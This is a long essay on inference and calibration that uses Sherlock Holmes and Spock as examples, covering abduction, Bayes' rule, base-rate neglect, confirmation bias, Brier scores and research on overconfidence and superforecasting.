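In Conan Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Sherlock Holmes meets Dr Watson in a hospital laboratory, shakes his hand and says, "You have been in Afghanistan, I perceive." Holmes is right, and Watson cannot think how he knew. Later, when they share rooms in Baker Street, Holmes explains that his train of thought had steps, though it took less than a second. The last column below adds explanations that he does not mention.

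| What Holmes saw | What he concluded | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A medical type with a military air | An army doctor | A ship's surgeon, or an officer visiting the hospital |
| A dark face but fair wrists | Just back from the tropics | A long sea voyage, or a sunny country outside the tropics |
| A haggard look | Hardship and sickness | An illness caught in London |
| A left arm held stiffly | A wound | A fall from a horse |
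| All of these together | Afghanistan | Service in any other hot country |

Some of the steps are weaker than they look. Holmes hardly needed to recognise a "medical type", because a mutual acquaintance had just introduced the man as "Dr. Watson". Afghanistan is not in the tropics, and Watson had left it months earlier. Since then he had sat on a hospital verandah in Peshawar and spent a month at sea, either of which could have tanned his face.

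Holmes calls his method deduction. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce would have called it abduction, a word he coined for reasoning from a fact to something that would explain it. nLab's *abductive reasoning*, an entry in an online reference work, gives his example of a bag of beans:

- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white.
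- Induction: these beans are from the bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction: these beans are white, and all the beans in the bag are white, so these beans are from the bag.

A valid deduction from true premises always has a true conclusion. Induction generalises from a sample, which may be unrepresentative. Abduction infers a likely source or cause, such as that some white beans came from a bag of white beans, and it can fail because white beans also come from other bags. Holmes reasons by abduction when he meets Watson. Army doctors come home from Afghanistan tanned and injured, and Watson is a tanned and injured army doctor, so Holmes concludes that he has been in Afghanistan.

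In the version of such arguments quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Peirce concludes only that "there is reason to suspect" the explanation is true, and testing comes afterwards. Modern philosophers mostly use "abduction" for a stronger inference, which accepts the best available explanation as true or probably true, and Holmes claims even more when he says "clearly".

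Hanzal (2023), in *Deduction, Abduction, and Creativity*, cites an example from "The Solitary Cyclist". Holmes sees a client's flattened fingertips and nearly takes her for a typist, but then he notices "a spirituality about the face" and decides that she is a musician. A new observation can overturn an abduction in this way, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added.

### Putting numbers on Afghanistan

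Bayes' rule lets us calculate how sure Holmes should have been. Suppose London has 240 army doctors recently home from hot countries. That number is made up, as are the proportions of them with a tan, a haggard face and a stiff arm.

| Where they served | Doctors now in London | Share with all the clues | Number with all the clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| India, away from the fighting | 100 | 3% | 3 |
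| Southern Africa | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Other hot countries | 50 | 4% | 2 |

Before looking at Watson's face and arm, Holmes should put the chance that Watson has come from Afghanistan at 60 in 240, or 25%. Afterwards he should raise it to 12 in 20, or 60%. The clues are good evidence, since doctors back from Afghanistan are four and a half times as likely as the others to have them. But if Holmes made the same deduction about all 20 men in London with these clues, he would be wrong about eight of them.

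The calculation also assumes that Watson is an army doctor. If there is a 20% chance that he is something else, such as a ship's surgeon who has never been near the war, the chance that he has been in Afghanistan falls to 48%.

More favorable assumptions help Holmes, but not enough. The Afghan war was large and recent, so perhaps the table should have twice as many doctors home from it. Then 24 of the 32 men with the clues, or 75%, have been there. If we keep the original figure of twelve, Holmes could be 95% sure only if fewer than one army doctor in London had the same clues without having been to Afghanistan.

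Afghanistan is the best single guess on any of these assumptions. A guess is enough for Holmes at a first meeting, because a mistake would only get him a puzzled look, but the same 60% chance of being right would be far too low to justify hanging somebody.

Maria Konnikova, who wrote a book about thinking like Holmes, defends his reasoning in Scientific American's *Lessons from Sherlock Holmes*. She contrasts him with participants in a Tversky and Kahneman experiment, who read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Given only two descriptions to choose from, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Konnikova says Holmes avoids this mistake by settling on "doctor" before "army doctor", and that he does not ignore base rates.

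Holmes takes his steps in a sensible order, but that does not justify his confidence. As in the bank teller problem, he should be less sure of "army doctor wounded in Afghanistan" than of "army doctor", but he seems equally sure of both. He also asks which place *could* have produced a man like this, when he needs to know how many such men each place has sent home.

### Eliminating the impossible

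Holmes's maxim that whatever remains after you eliminate the impossible must be the truth seems to answer this complaint. Hanzal shows that under ideal conditions it would turn abduction into deduction. If a burglar can enter only by the door or the window, and he did not use the door, he must have used the window. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is reliable only if the list of explanations is complete and none was ruled out by mistake.

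A made-up murder shows how much depends on those two conditions. Holmes gives a total of 89% to four relatives who wanted the victim's money, 1% to a frail vicar, and 10% to somebody he has not thought of. All four relatives then produce alibis, and nothing new turns up about the vicar. If the alibis are perfect, the vicar's chance of being guilty rises to 1 in 11, or 9%. If one guilty person in twenty could fake such an alibi, the relatives keep about 4.5 of their original 89 percentage points, and the vicar's chance rises to only about 6.5%. Either way, the last suspect on the list is very probably innocent, so "however improbable" is the worst part of the maxim, because a detective who followed it would still conclude that the vicar was guilty.

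The same difficulty arises in science. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *Inferring the unconfirmed*, quote the maxim and ask whether scientists may infer that a theory is true because nobody knows an acceptable alternative. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation we have thought of may be "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that we can always complete the list of explanations by adding "none of the above", but this option usually predicts nothing, so we can't tell how well it fits the evidence.

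Astronomy provides an example of each outcome. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Leverrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. The right explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had proposed before 1915.

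Conan Doyle improved the maxim in a late story, "The Blanched Soldier". Holmes admits there that several explanations may remain, in which case "one tries test after test" until one of them has convincing support. This is close to what Peirce recommended.

Ordinary people also like simple explanations. The Stanford entry describes experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations compared with complicated ones. But in experiments by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach, participants who gave more weight to how well a hypothesis explained the evidence tended to be more accurate. Looking for a good explanation is a reasonable way to start, as long as one also asks how common the proposed cause is.

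### Forgetting how common things are

People often fail to ask this question even when they have the number that answers it. The best-known test is a problem about breast cancer. Of the women who attend a screening, 1% have the disease. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman's mammogram is positive, what is the chance that she has breast cancer?

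Many people give an answer near 80%. They confuse the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, much as Holmes confuses how Afghanistan would affect a doctor with whether this doctor has been there. The problem is easier when it is stated in counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* uses 10,000 women as its example. Of the 100 with cancer, 80 test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 without it. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%.

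Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that about 4% of people solve Bayesian reasoning problems when given percentages, and about 24% when given natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that one reason most people still fail with natural frequencies is that many turn the counts back into probabilities before calculating.

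Doctors make the same mistakes. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, only 21% of 160 gynaecologists got a mammogram problem right, slightly fewer than would be expected from guessing among the four answers offered. After they learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% got it right. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students averaged 7% correct with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies.

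The latest results are no better. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, stated in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined accuracy with how certain people said they were. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones, but the groups had 19 and 11 people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

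One of the problems was about rapid Covid tests, and Hefter and colleagues give figures for it from Germany's public health institute. The test detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of healthy people. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, there will be about 4 true positives and 200 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being infected. With the same test, if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, there will be 800 true positives and 180 false ones, and the chance rises to about 82%.

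Surgeons neglect base rates too, even in cases from their own field. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives the example of a suspected wrist fracture with an initial probability of 5%. A positive scan raises that probability to only about 15%, because the scan also gives false alarms.

Fenwick and colleagues stress that training in Bayes' rule helps and that its effects can last, so these experiments don't show that people are unable to learn it. But a detective has a harder task than the people in the experiments, because nobody tells him how many tanned doctors there are in London.

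### Looking for evidence that fits

Holmes warns Watson that "it is a capital mistake to theorize before you have all the evidence", because it biases the judgement. He is right about the bias, but a detective who followed this rule would wait for complete information, like a Straw Vulcan, and without a theory he would not know which evidence to look for. How he tests the theory matters more than when he forms it.

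Peter Wason's number puzzle, which Harry Potter gives Hermione in *Methods of Rationality*, shows how inference tends to go wrong. In Wason's 1960 experiment, only 6 of 29 people gave the right rule at their first attempt. Most of the others had, like Hermione, tried sets of numbers that fitted their theory.

The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing a theory with examples that fit it is often sensible. If your theory is "numbers that go up by two" and the real rule is "even numbers that go up by two", trying 1, 3, 5 will get a "no" and show you your mistake. Wason's puzzle is hard because the real rule, any increasing numbers, is broader than the theories people form, so every set that fits their theory also fits the rule. A detective who suspects the butler has the same problem if he looks only for facts that would be true of a guilty butler, when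 most of them would be true of anybody in the house.

Wason's other famous puzzle uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. About one person in ten typically gets this right. Many choose A and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule.

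People do far better when the rule is social. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The cards showed a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a person of 22 and a person of 16. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved the version with abstract symbols. Some psychologists think we have a special ability to spot cheats. Others say that familiarity helps, or that looking for rule-breakers is a different task from finding out whether a rule is true.

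A similar problem matters more in real investigations. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two years later, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. Each pair was actually one that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one said there was not enough information to decide, and one stood by the original decision.

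The study involved only five examiners and a very strong false hint, so it shows that experts can be swayed but provides little evidence of how often they are. In a larger test published in 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave prints to 169 examiners without such hints. The examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. Fingerprint examiners have real skill, which is a good reason not to tell them what result the detective hopes for.

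Detectives seem to be vulnerable in a similar way. In 2008 Karl Ask, Anna Rebelius and Pär Anders Granhag had police trainees assess evidence in a case that already had a suspect. The trainees judged the same kind of evidence to be less reliable when it pointed away from the suspect, and the difference was larger for witness testimony than for DNA. An ideal reasoner may also doubt a witness who contradicts a well-supported theory, so some of this scepticism could be justified. But a detective who discounts evidence because it contradicts a theory may then mistakenly treat the theory as having passed a test.

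### Reading faces and rooms

Holmes has written a magazine article, "The Book of Life", in which he claims that nobody can deceive a trained observer. Real observers are barely better than a coin. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (2016), report an average accuracy of 54% across hundreds of experiments. People correctly judged 61% of true statements and 48% of lies. (The students in the *Lie to Me* experiment did somewhat better than this average.)

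Most everyday statements are true, which makes an accusation of lying even less trustworthy. Suppose 10 in every 100 statements are lies. An observer with average accuracy would catch about 5 of the lies and mistake about 35 of the 90 true statements for lies. Only about 12% of her accusations would be correct, compared with 10% if she accused people at random.

Ten Brinke and colleagues think that people unconsciously detect lies better than these figures suggest. In one experiment, people saw a liar's face too briefly to notice it, and were then quicker to sort words such as "deception". In another, people felt less comfortable after a friend had lied to them, although they did no better than chance when asked whether the friend was lying. The researchers argue that calling somebody a liar can harm us socially, so we keep the suspicion out of mind unless being fooled would harm us more.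 They admit that the effects on word-sorting are modest, and many of their predictions were untested when they wrote. Holmes would have little use for this unease, because he couldn't tell from it which statement was false.

Timothy Levine, who led the *Lie to Me* study, gives a simpler explanation in *Deception and Deception Detection*. He says a few people lie so badly that they give themselves away, but for everyone else, seeming honest has little to do with being honest. If 8% of people were transparent and observers guessed at the rest, the observers would be right about 54% of the time (8% plus half of the remaining 92%). In ordinary life, Levine says, people mostly discover lies later, from a confession or from evidence that the statement was false. Holmes is therefore a better model when he examines physical evidence than when he reads faces.

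An observer can learn more from belongings. In 2002 Samuel Gosling and colleagues sent small teams into 94 offices and 83 bedrooms while the occupants were out. The observers rated each occupant on five broad traits, and the researchers compared these ratings with those given by the occupants themselves and people who knew them. The correlation was 0.65 in bedrooms and 0.46 in offices for openness to new experience, 0.33 and 0.24 for conscientiousness, and only 0.20 and about zero for agreeableness.

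If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 means that the observers could look at two bedrooms and pick the more open occupant about 73% of the time. With a correlation of 0.20, they would be right about 56% of the time. These figures come from the observers' averaged ratings, and a single observer would probably do worse. A bedroom does contain information about its owner's tendencies, but Gosling's observers were not trying to infer specific facts, such as where the owner had been wounded.

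### The case for Holmes

Holmes's enormous knowledge of crime gives him an advantage over most people in these experiments. He tells Watson that misdeeds have a "strong family resemblance", and that it would be odd if someone who knew the details of a thousand couldn't unravel the next. In *Sherlock Holmes* (2007), the psychologists André Didierjean and Fernand Gobet compare the detective with what researchers know about experts in science, sports and games, who notice things that novices miss and rely on a large store of knowledge. They find both features in the stories, and think Conan Doyle understood something important about expertise.

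Didierjean and Gobet (2008), in *Can Sherlock Holmes help cognitive psychology?*, describe how Holmes uses that store. At a murder scene he recalls the death of one Van Jansen in Utrecht in 1834, and he often solves a case by adapting an old one. Psychologists call this case-based reasoning. His speed is also realistic. Holmes says he concluded that Watson had been in Afghanistan without being conscious of the steps, and chess masters also see a good move before they have calculated it. By one estimate, masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

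Didierjean and Gobet do not treat Holmes as evidence about real minds. They quote some lines only as jokes, such as Holmes's fear that marriage would bias his judgement. Holmes's resemblance to real experts shows that Conan Doyle was good at describing how experts think. Whether anyone could become an expert at reading strangers depends on the subject matter as well as the person.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains when intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied its successes in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue brings back something stored in memory that supplies the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable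 cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it. At first they could not explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of cues, some new to the medical literature. If real experts struggle to report their cues, Holmes's tidy account of his own reasoning may be a story he put together afterwards.

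Experts on world politics fail the first condition. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, they forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because no information available at the time would have predicted those events. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

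An earlier review by James Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians and nurses were on both lists, because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think this mix of strengths and weaknesses is normal. They also warn that people cannot tell their own skilled hunches from baseless ones, because both can feel equally certain.

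By these standards, some of what Holmes does is possible. Conan Doyle partly modelled him on Joseph Bell, a surgeon who had taught him in Edinburgh. In his memoirs, Conan Doyle describes Bell telling a patient that he had recently left a Highland regiment, where he was a non-commissioned officer, and had been stationed in Barbados. The man had kept his hat on, as soldiers did, he had an air of authority, and he had elephantiasis, which Bell associated with the West Indies. We have this story because Bell was right, and nobody seems to have counted his mistakes. But Bell had good conditions for learning, because trades and regiments left regular marks on people, he saw a great many patients, and each one could tell him immediately whether he was right.

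Judging who is guilty is much harder to learn this way. A detective who suspects the wrong person may not find out for years, if ever. If he presses an innocent suspect until she confesses, he will probably remember the case as a success and trust the same kind of hunch next time.

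## Stating the odds: Spock's predictions and human calibration

In the *Star Trek* episode "Errand of Mercy" (1967), Captain Kirk asks Spock the odds of their getting out alive. Spock says it is difficult to be precise, then puts them at approximately 7,824.7 to 1. Scholars Online's *Mr. Spock, Pseudo-scientist* objects that arithmetic cannot make an answer more exact than the guesses that went into it, which would be very rough in the middle of a military operation. The decimal place is absurd, because Spock would have to watch trillions of people try to escape to learn from experience that the odds were 7,824.7 to 1 rather than 7,825 to 1.

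Kirk and Spock escape, but one escape can't show that the odds were wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But an officer who states odds for years leaves a much longer record to judge them by.

### Scoring a forecast

A perfectly calibrated person is right about 60% of the claims she makes with 60% confidence, 70% of those she makes with 70% confidence, and so on. Galef's *Calibration practice questions* includes a forty-question quiz for measuring this. For each question, such as whether Germany or France had more people in 2019, you circle an answer and a confidence level between 55% and 95%. Then you work out what share of your answers at each confidence level were right.

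Forty questions give only a rough measure of one person's calibration. Someone who marks eight answers "95% sure" has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one wrong even if her confidence is exactly right, and a single mistake lowers her accuracy on those eight to 88%.

Calibration is also only part of what we want from a forecaster. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says "30%" every morning. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Another forecaster says "90%" on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. She says "15%" on the other 80, and it rains on 12. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are much more useful because they separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

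The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that captures the difference. For a single yes-or-no forecast, it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. The man who always says "30%" scores 0.21 and his rival scores 0.12.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
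|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.00003 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confident forecaster in the first row beats the cautious one in the second by 0.16 when the event happens and loses to him by 0.63 when it doesn't, so she does better on average only if such events happen at least 80% of the time. Forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If you think the chance of rain is 70%, you can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying "50%" and 0.30 by saying "100%" (lower is better).

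*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post about forecasting, warns that a Brier score means little without something to compare it with. Its imagined oracle has an impressive-sounding score of 0.085, but the questions may have been easy. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes a real example from *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*. Poll analysts won great praise in 2012 for calling all fifty states correctly in the American presidential election, but predicting that each state would vote as it did in 2008 would have got forty-eight right.

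### Why "impossible" is different

Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever that evidence is.

Suppose one officer puts the odds that a planet is inhabited at a million to one against, and another says it is impossible. Two independent signals then arrive, each a thousand times more likely if the planet is inhabited than if it isn't. The first officer multiplies his odds by a thousand twice and ends up at about 50%. The second stays at zero, and by the same reasoning no further evidence should change his estimate.

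The ideal reasoner assigns zero probability to a hypothesis that the evidence rules out, but he is certain of the evidence. Real people misread instruments and misremember what they saw, so they should reserve "impossible" for contradictions, such as a married bachelor. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

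The Brier score is lenient here. The penalty for a mistaken "impossible" is 1, hardly more than the 0.98 for a mistaken "1%". The log score is much harsher. As *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains, it depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if she gave it 50%, 4.6 if she gave it 1%, and infinite if she called it impossible.

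Claims of 100% have the same fault, even when they turn out to be true. In the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, a CIA analyst called Maya is 100% sure that Osama bin Laden is living in a compound in Pakistan. Knowt's *The Superforecaster's Mindset*, a set of study notes, calls her "right but unreasonable", because the man inside could have been another terrorist, a drug trafficker or an Afghan warlord, and these small chances add up. The real CIA officers' estimates centred on about 70%. President Obama reportedly listened to them and called the question "fifty-fifty". This reminded Tetlock and Gardner of Amos Tversky's remark that most people have only three settings for probability: "gonna happen", "not gonna happen" and "maybe".

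### Counting Spock's predictions

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on prediction markets, suggests that we can easily test our calibration by checking whether things we give a 0% chance ever happen. Julia Galef did this for Spock's predictions in her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021).

Jackson quotes her account of the method in *Expert says Spock is a 'caricature' of rationality*. She searched every *Star Trek* episode and film transcript she could find for Spock's use of words such as "odds", "probability", "chance", "definitely" and "probably". Once a prediction was resolved, she recorded whether it had come true. Events that he called "impossible" happened 83% of the time. She also found that the more confident he was that something would happen, the less likely it was to happen.

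Jackson's article does not give the number of predictions, so the 83% could mean five out of six. A word search would also miss predictions that Spock makes without using the search terms. *Comparing Spock's predictions to a coin flip*, by the programmer g-leech, contains a list of 24 predictions, which gives some idea of the likely scale. g-leech turned Spock's words into numbers, with "impossible" as 0% and "likely" as 75%, and recorded what happened. The list has no stated source, and its figure for "impossible" events differs slightly from Galef's.

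| Probability Spock gave | Number of predictions | Times the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 7 |
| 10% or 25% | 5 | 2 |
| 75% to 82.5% | 6 | 4 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 1 |

Spock's Brier score is 0.57, where lower is better. He would have averaged 0.50 by tossing a coin for each question and stating the result as a certainty, and he would have scored 0.25 by saying "50%" every time. If Kirk had reversed each of Spock's probabilities, treating 90% as 10%, for example, he would have scored 0.29, which is much better than Spock's score but slightly worse than saying "50%" every time.

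On this list, Galef's inverse relationship comes entirely from the top and bottom rows, where Spock was certain or nearly certain. On the other 11 predictions, the events he thought likely happened more often than the ones he thought unlikely, and he scores 0.25, the same as someone who always says "50%".

The conversion from words to numbers doesn't explain the result. In a survey reported in *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of answers ranged from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 5% to 10% for "highly unlikely", so g-leech's figures are reasonable. Reading Spock's "impossible" as 1% hardly changes his score.

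Spock does deserve credit for often giving numbers. Even if his figures are terrible, Kirk knows what they mean and can find out when they are wrong. Verbal estimates can mean different things to different people. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. Their chief, Sherman Kent, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His team had all agreed to the phrase, but when he asked them what they had meant by it, one analyst said 80% and another 20%. Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy thought the odds were much better.

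### The writers' sample

Galef concludes that Spock is a caricature of a rational person. But a television series is an unusual sample of events, so even an excellent forecaster might look foolish in it.

Suppose Spock is perfectly calibrated, and over his career he gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 events. Ten of them happen. The writers make episodes out of all ten, because a miraculous escape is exciting, but out of only two of the 990 that didn't happen. A viewer who keeps count will find that the events Spock gave a 1% chance happened 10 times out of 12, or 83% of the time.

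The writers invented Spock's escapes rather than selecting them from a longer record of missions. Steven Novella, a physician who blogs about scepticism, argues in *Spock vs Holmes* (2021) that stating the odds is an easy way to create tension. A character known for calculation announces that the crew will almost certainly die, and then they survive. Novella thinks the writers used the trick so often that it stopped working. He no longer worried when Spock said the odds were against the crew, because Spock was always wrong about such things.

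Galef's count is therefore good evidence about how *Star Trek* writers use probabilities, but weak evidence that a logical person would make bad forecasts. Spock can still be criticized for calling events "impossible" that then happen. A calibrated forecaster's 1% chances could keep happening on television because writers choose which events to show, but an event he correctly calls impossible should never happen, whatever the writers choose.

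The other is Galef's complaint that the Straw Vulcan doesn't learn from failed predictions. It applies to Spock's odds as well, because the ship keeps escaping in the world the writers made. Kirk seems to have noticed this, since, as Novella points out, he ignores the figures, which no good captain would do if he believed them.

### How sure people are of what they know

Real people are overconfident too, though rarely on Spock's scale. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people factual questions with two possible answers, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and had them state the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right only about 73%. When they gave odds of between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right about 85% to 90% of the time. Unlike Spock,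 they were right more often when they were more confident.

People look more overconfident when the questions are harder. In another 1977 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed people children's drawings and asked whether each child was European or Asian. Participants were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing, but their average confidence was 68%. The gap shrinks as questions get easier, and on very easy ones people tend to be less confident than they should be. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

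Part of the effect may come from how researchers choose their questions. In her quiz, Galef asks whether the elephant is the world's largest mammal, whether the platypus is the only mammal that lays eggs, and whether helium is the lightest element. The answer to each is no, because blue whales are larger, echidnas also lay eggs, and hydrogen is lighter, but a sensible person with fair general knowledge could easily say yes. Quiz-setters like such questions because the answers are surprising, which is much the same reason scriptwriters like unlikely escapes.

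Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting tested this explanation in 1991. German students who answered a typical set of general-knowledge questions were overconfident as usual, with average confidence of about 67% and 53% of answers right. The researchers also asked the students which of two German cities was larger, drawing the pairs at random so that none were picked for being tricky. On these questions the students were not overconfident, with average confidence of about 71% and 72% of answers right.

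This is a serious objection to the older studies, but it applies mainly to one kind of overconfidence. Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds in 2008. A student who expects 80 marks in an exam and gets 65 has overestimated herself. If she thinks she did better than most of the class and didn't, she has overplaced herself. If she says she is 90% sure that her mark will fall between 78 and 82, she is claiming to know it far more exactly than she does, which is overprecision.

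People are often overconfident in one of the first two senses and underconfident in the other. After a hard exam, they tend to overestimate their own marks but believe they did worse than others, because they imagine everyone else found it easier. After an easy exam, they tend to underestimate their marks but believe they did better than others.

Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. In a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, Harvard students gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of unfamiliar quantities. About 43% of the true values fell outside those ranges. Product on Purpose's *Interval Calibration Check*, a guide to checking estimates, says that when a person's "90%" has usually meant 50%, the figure "is not a confidence level, it is a habit of speech". Spock's 7,824.7 to 1 is an extreme example of this habit.

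### Who is well calibrated

Some people do much better. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied forecasters at the US National Weather Service and found that rain fell about as often as the forecasters said it would, across nearly the whole range of probabilities. The forecasters worked under the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe for trustworthy intuition. Weather is fairly regular, and a forecaster who says "70%" today finds out tomorrow whether it rained. Forecasters also have to state a probability every day for years.

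Doctors were less accurate in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. The doctors estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and when they put it at nearly 90%, only about one patient in five had the disease. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so the estimates may have reflected how worried the doctors were. According to the statistician Nate Silver, the commercial Weather Channel used to overstate low chances of rain for a similar reason. When it announced a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time, because viewers resent an unexpected soaking more than an unexpected fine day.

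Experience without feedback can make calibration worse. Tetlock and Gardner write that police officers are much worse at spotting lies than they think, and that the gap between their confidence and their skill grows with experience.

Organisations can be as badly calibrated as individuals. According to an essay in Fast Company (2024), NASA had officially predicted one failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, despite strong evidence that the risk was higher. *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 on the programme's 25th flight. If the official figure had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle that early would have been about 1 in 4,000. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights.

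People who don't write down their forecasts can't learn from them, because they remember them as more accurate than they were. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely it was that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them what they had said. On average they remembered a figure 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given.

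Galef says that most people can become very well calibrated in a couple of hours of practice, at least on one kind of question. An experiment Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1980 supports her claim. They gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback, and almost all the improvement came right after the first session. The skill carried over to some other tasks but not at all to others, so practice on trivia questions may not improve a person's forecasts of war much.

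### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers over the internet.

*Superforecasting* reports that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat the other universities by 30% to 70% and did better than professional intelligence analysts who could see classified information. After two years, IARPA dropped the other teams.

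A large part of this success came from selection. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, so a good deal of their accuracy came from skill. If it had all been luck, the superforecasters would have fallen back to the average the next year. They scored higher than about 80% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, which is well short of genius, while the ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70%.

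Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the average of people working alone by about 10%. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these percentages are reductions in the Brier score, and the people working alone scored 0.20, then the ordinary teams would score 0.18, the markets about 0.14 and the superteams between 0.10 and 0.12. Tetlock's colleagues in finance objected that the markets had too few traders for a fair comparison, and he accepted that they might be right.

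The project also pushed its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, turning 70% into perhaps 85%. There is a good reason for this, though it looks overconfident: averaging forecasts doesn't combine the evidence behind them. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different clue that justifies 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so somebody who knew both would say 84%, but the average of the two opinions would still be 70%.

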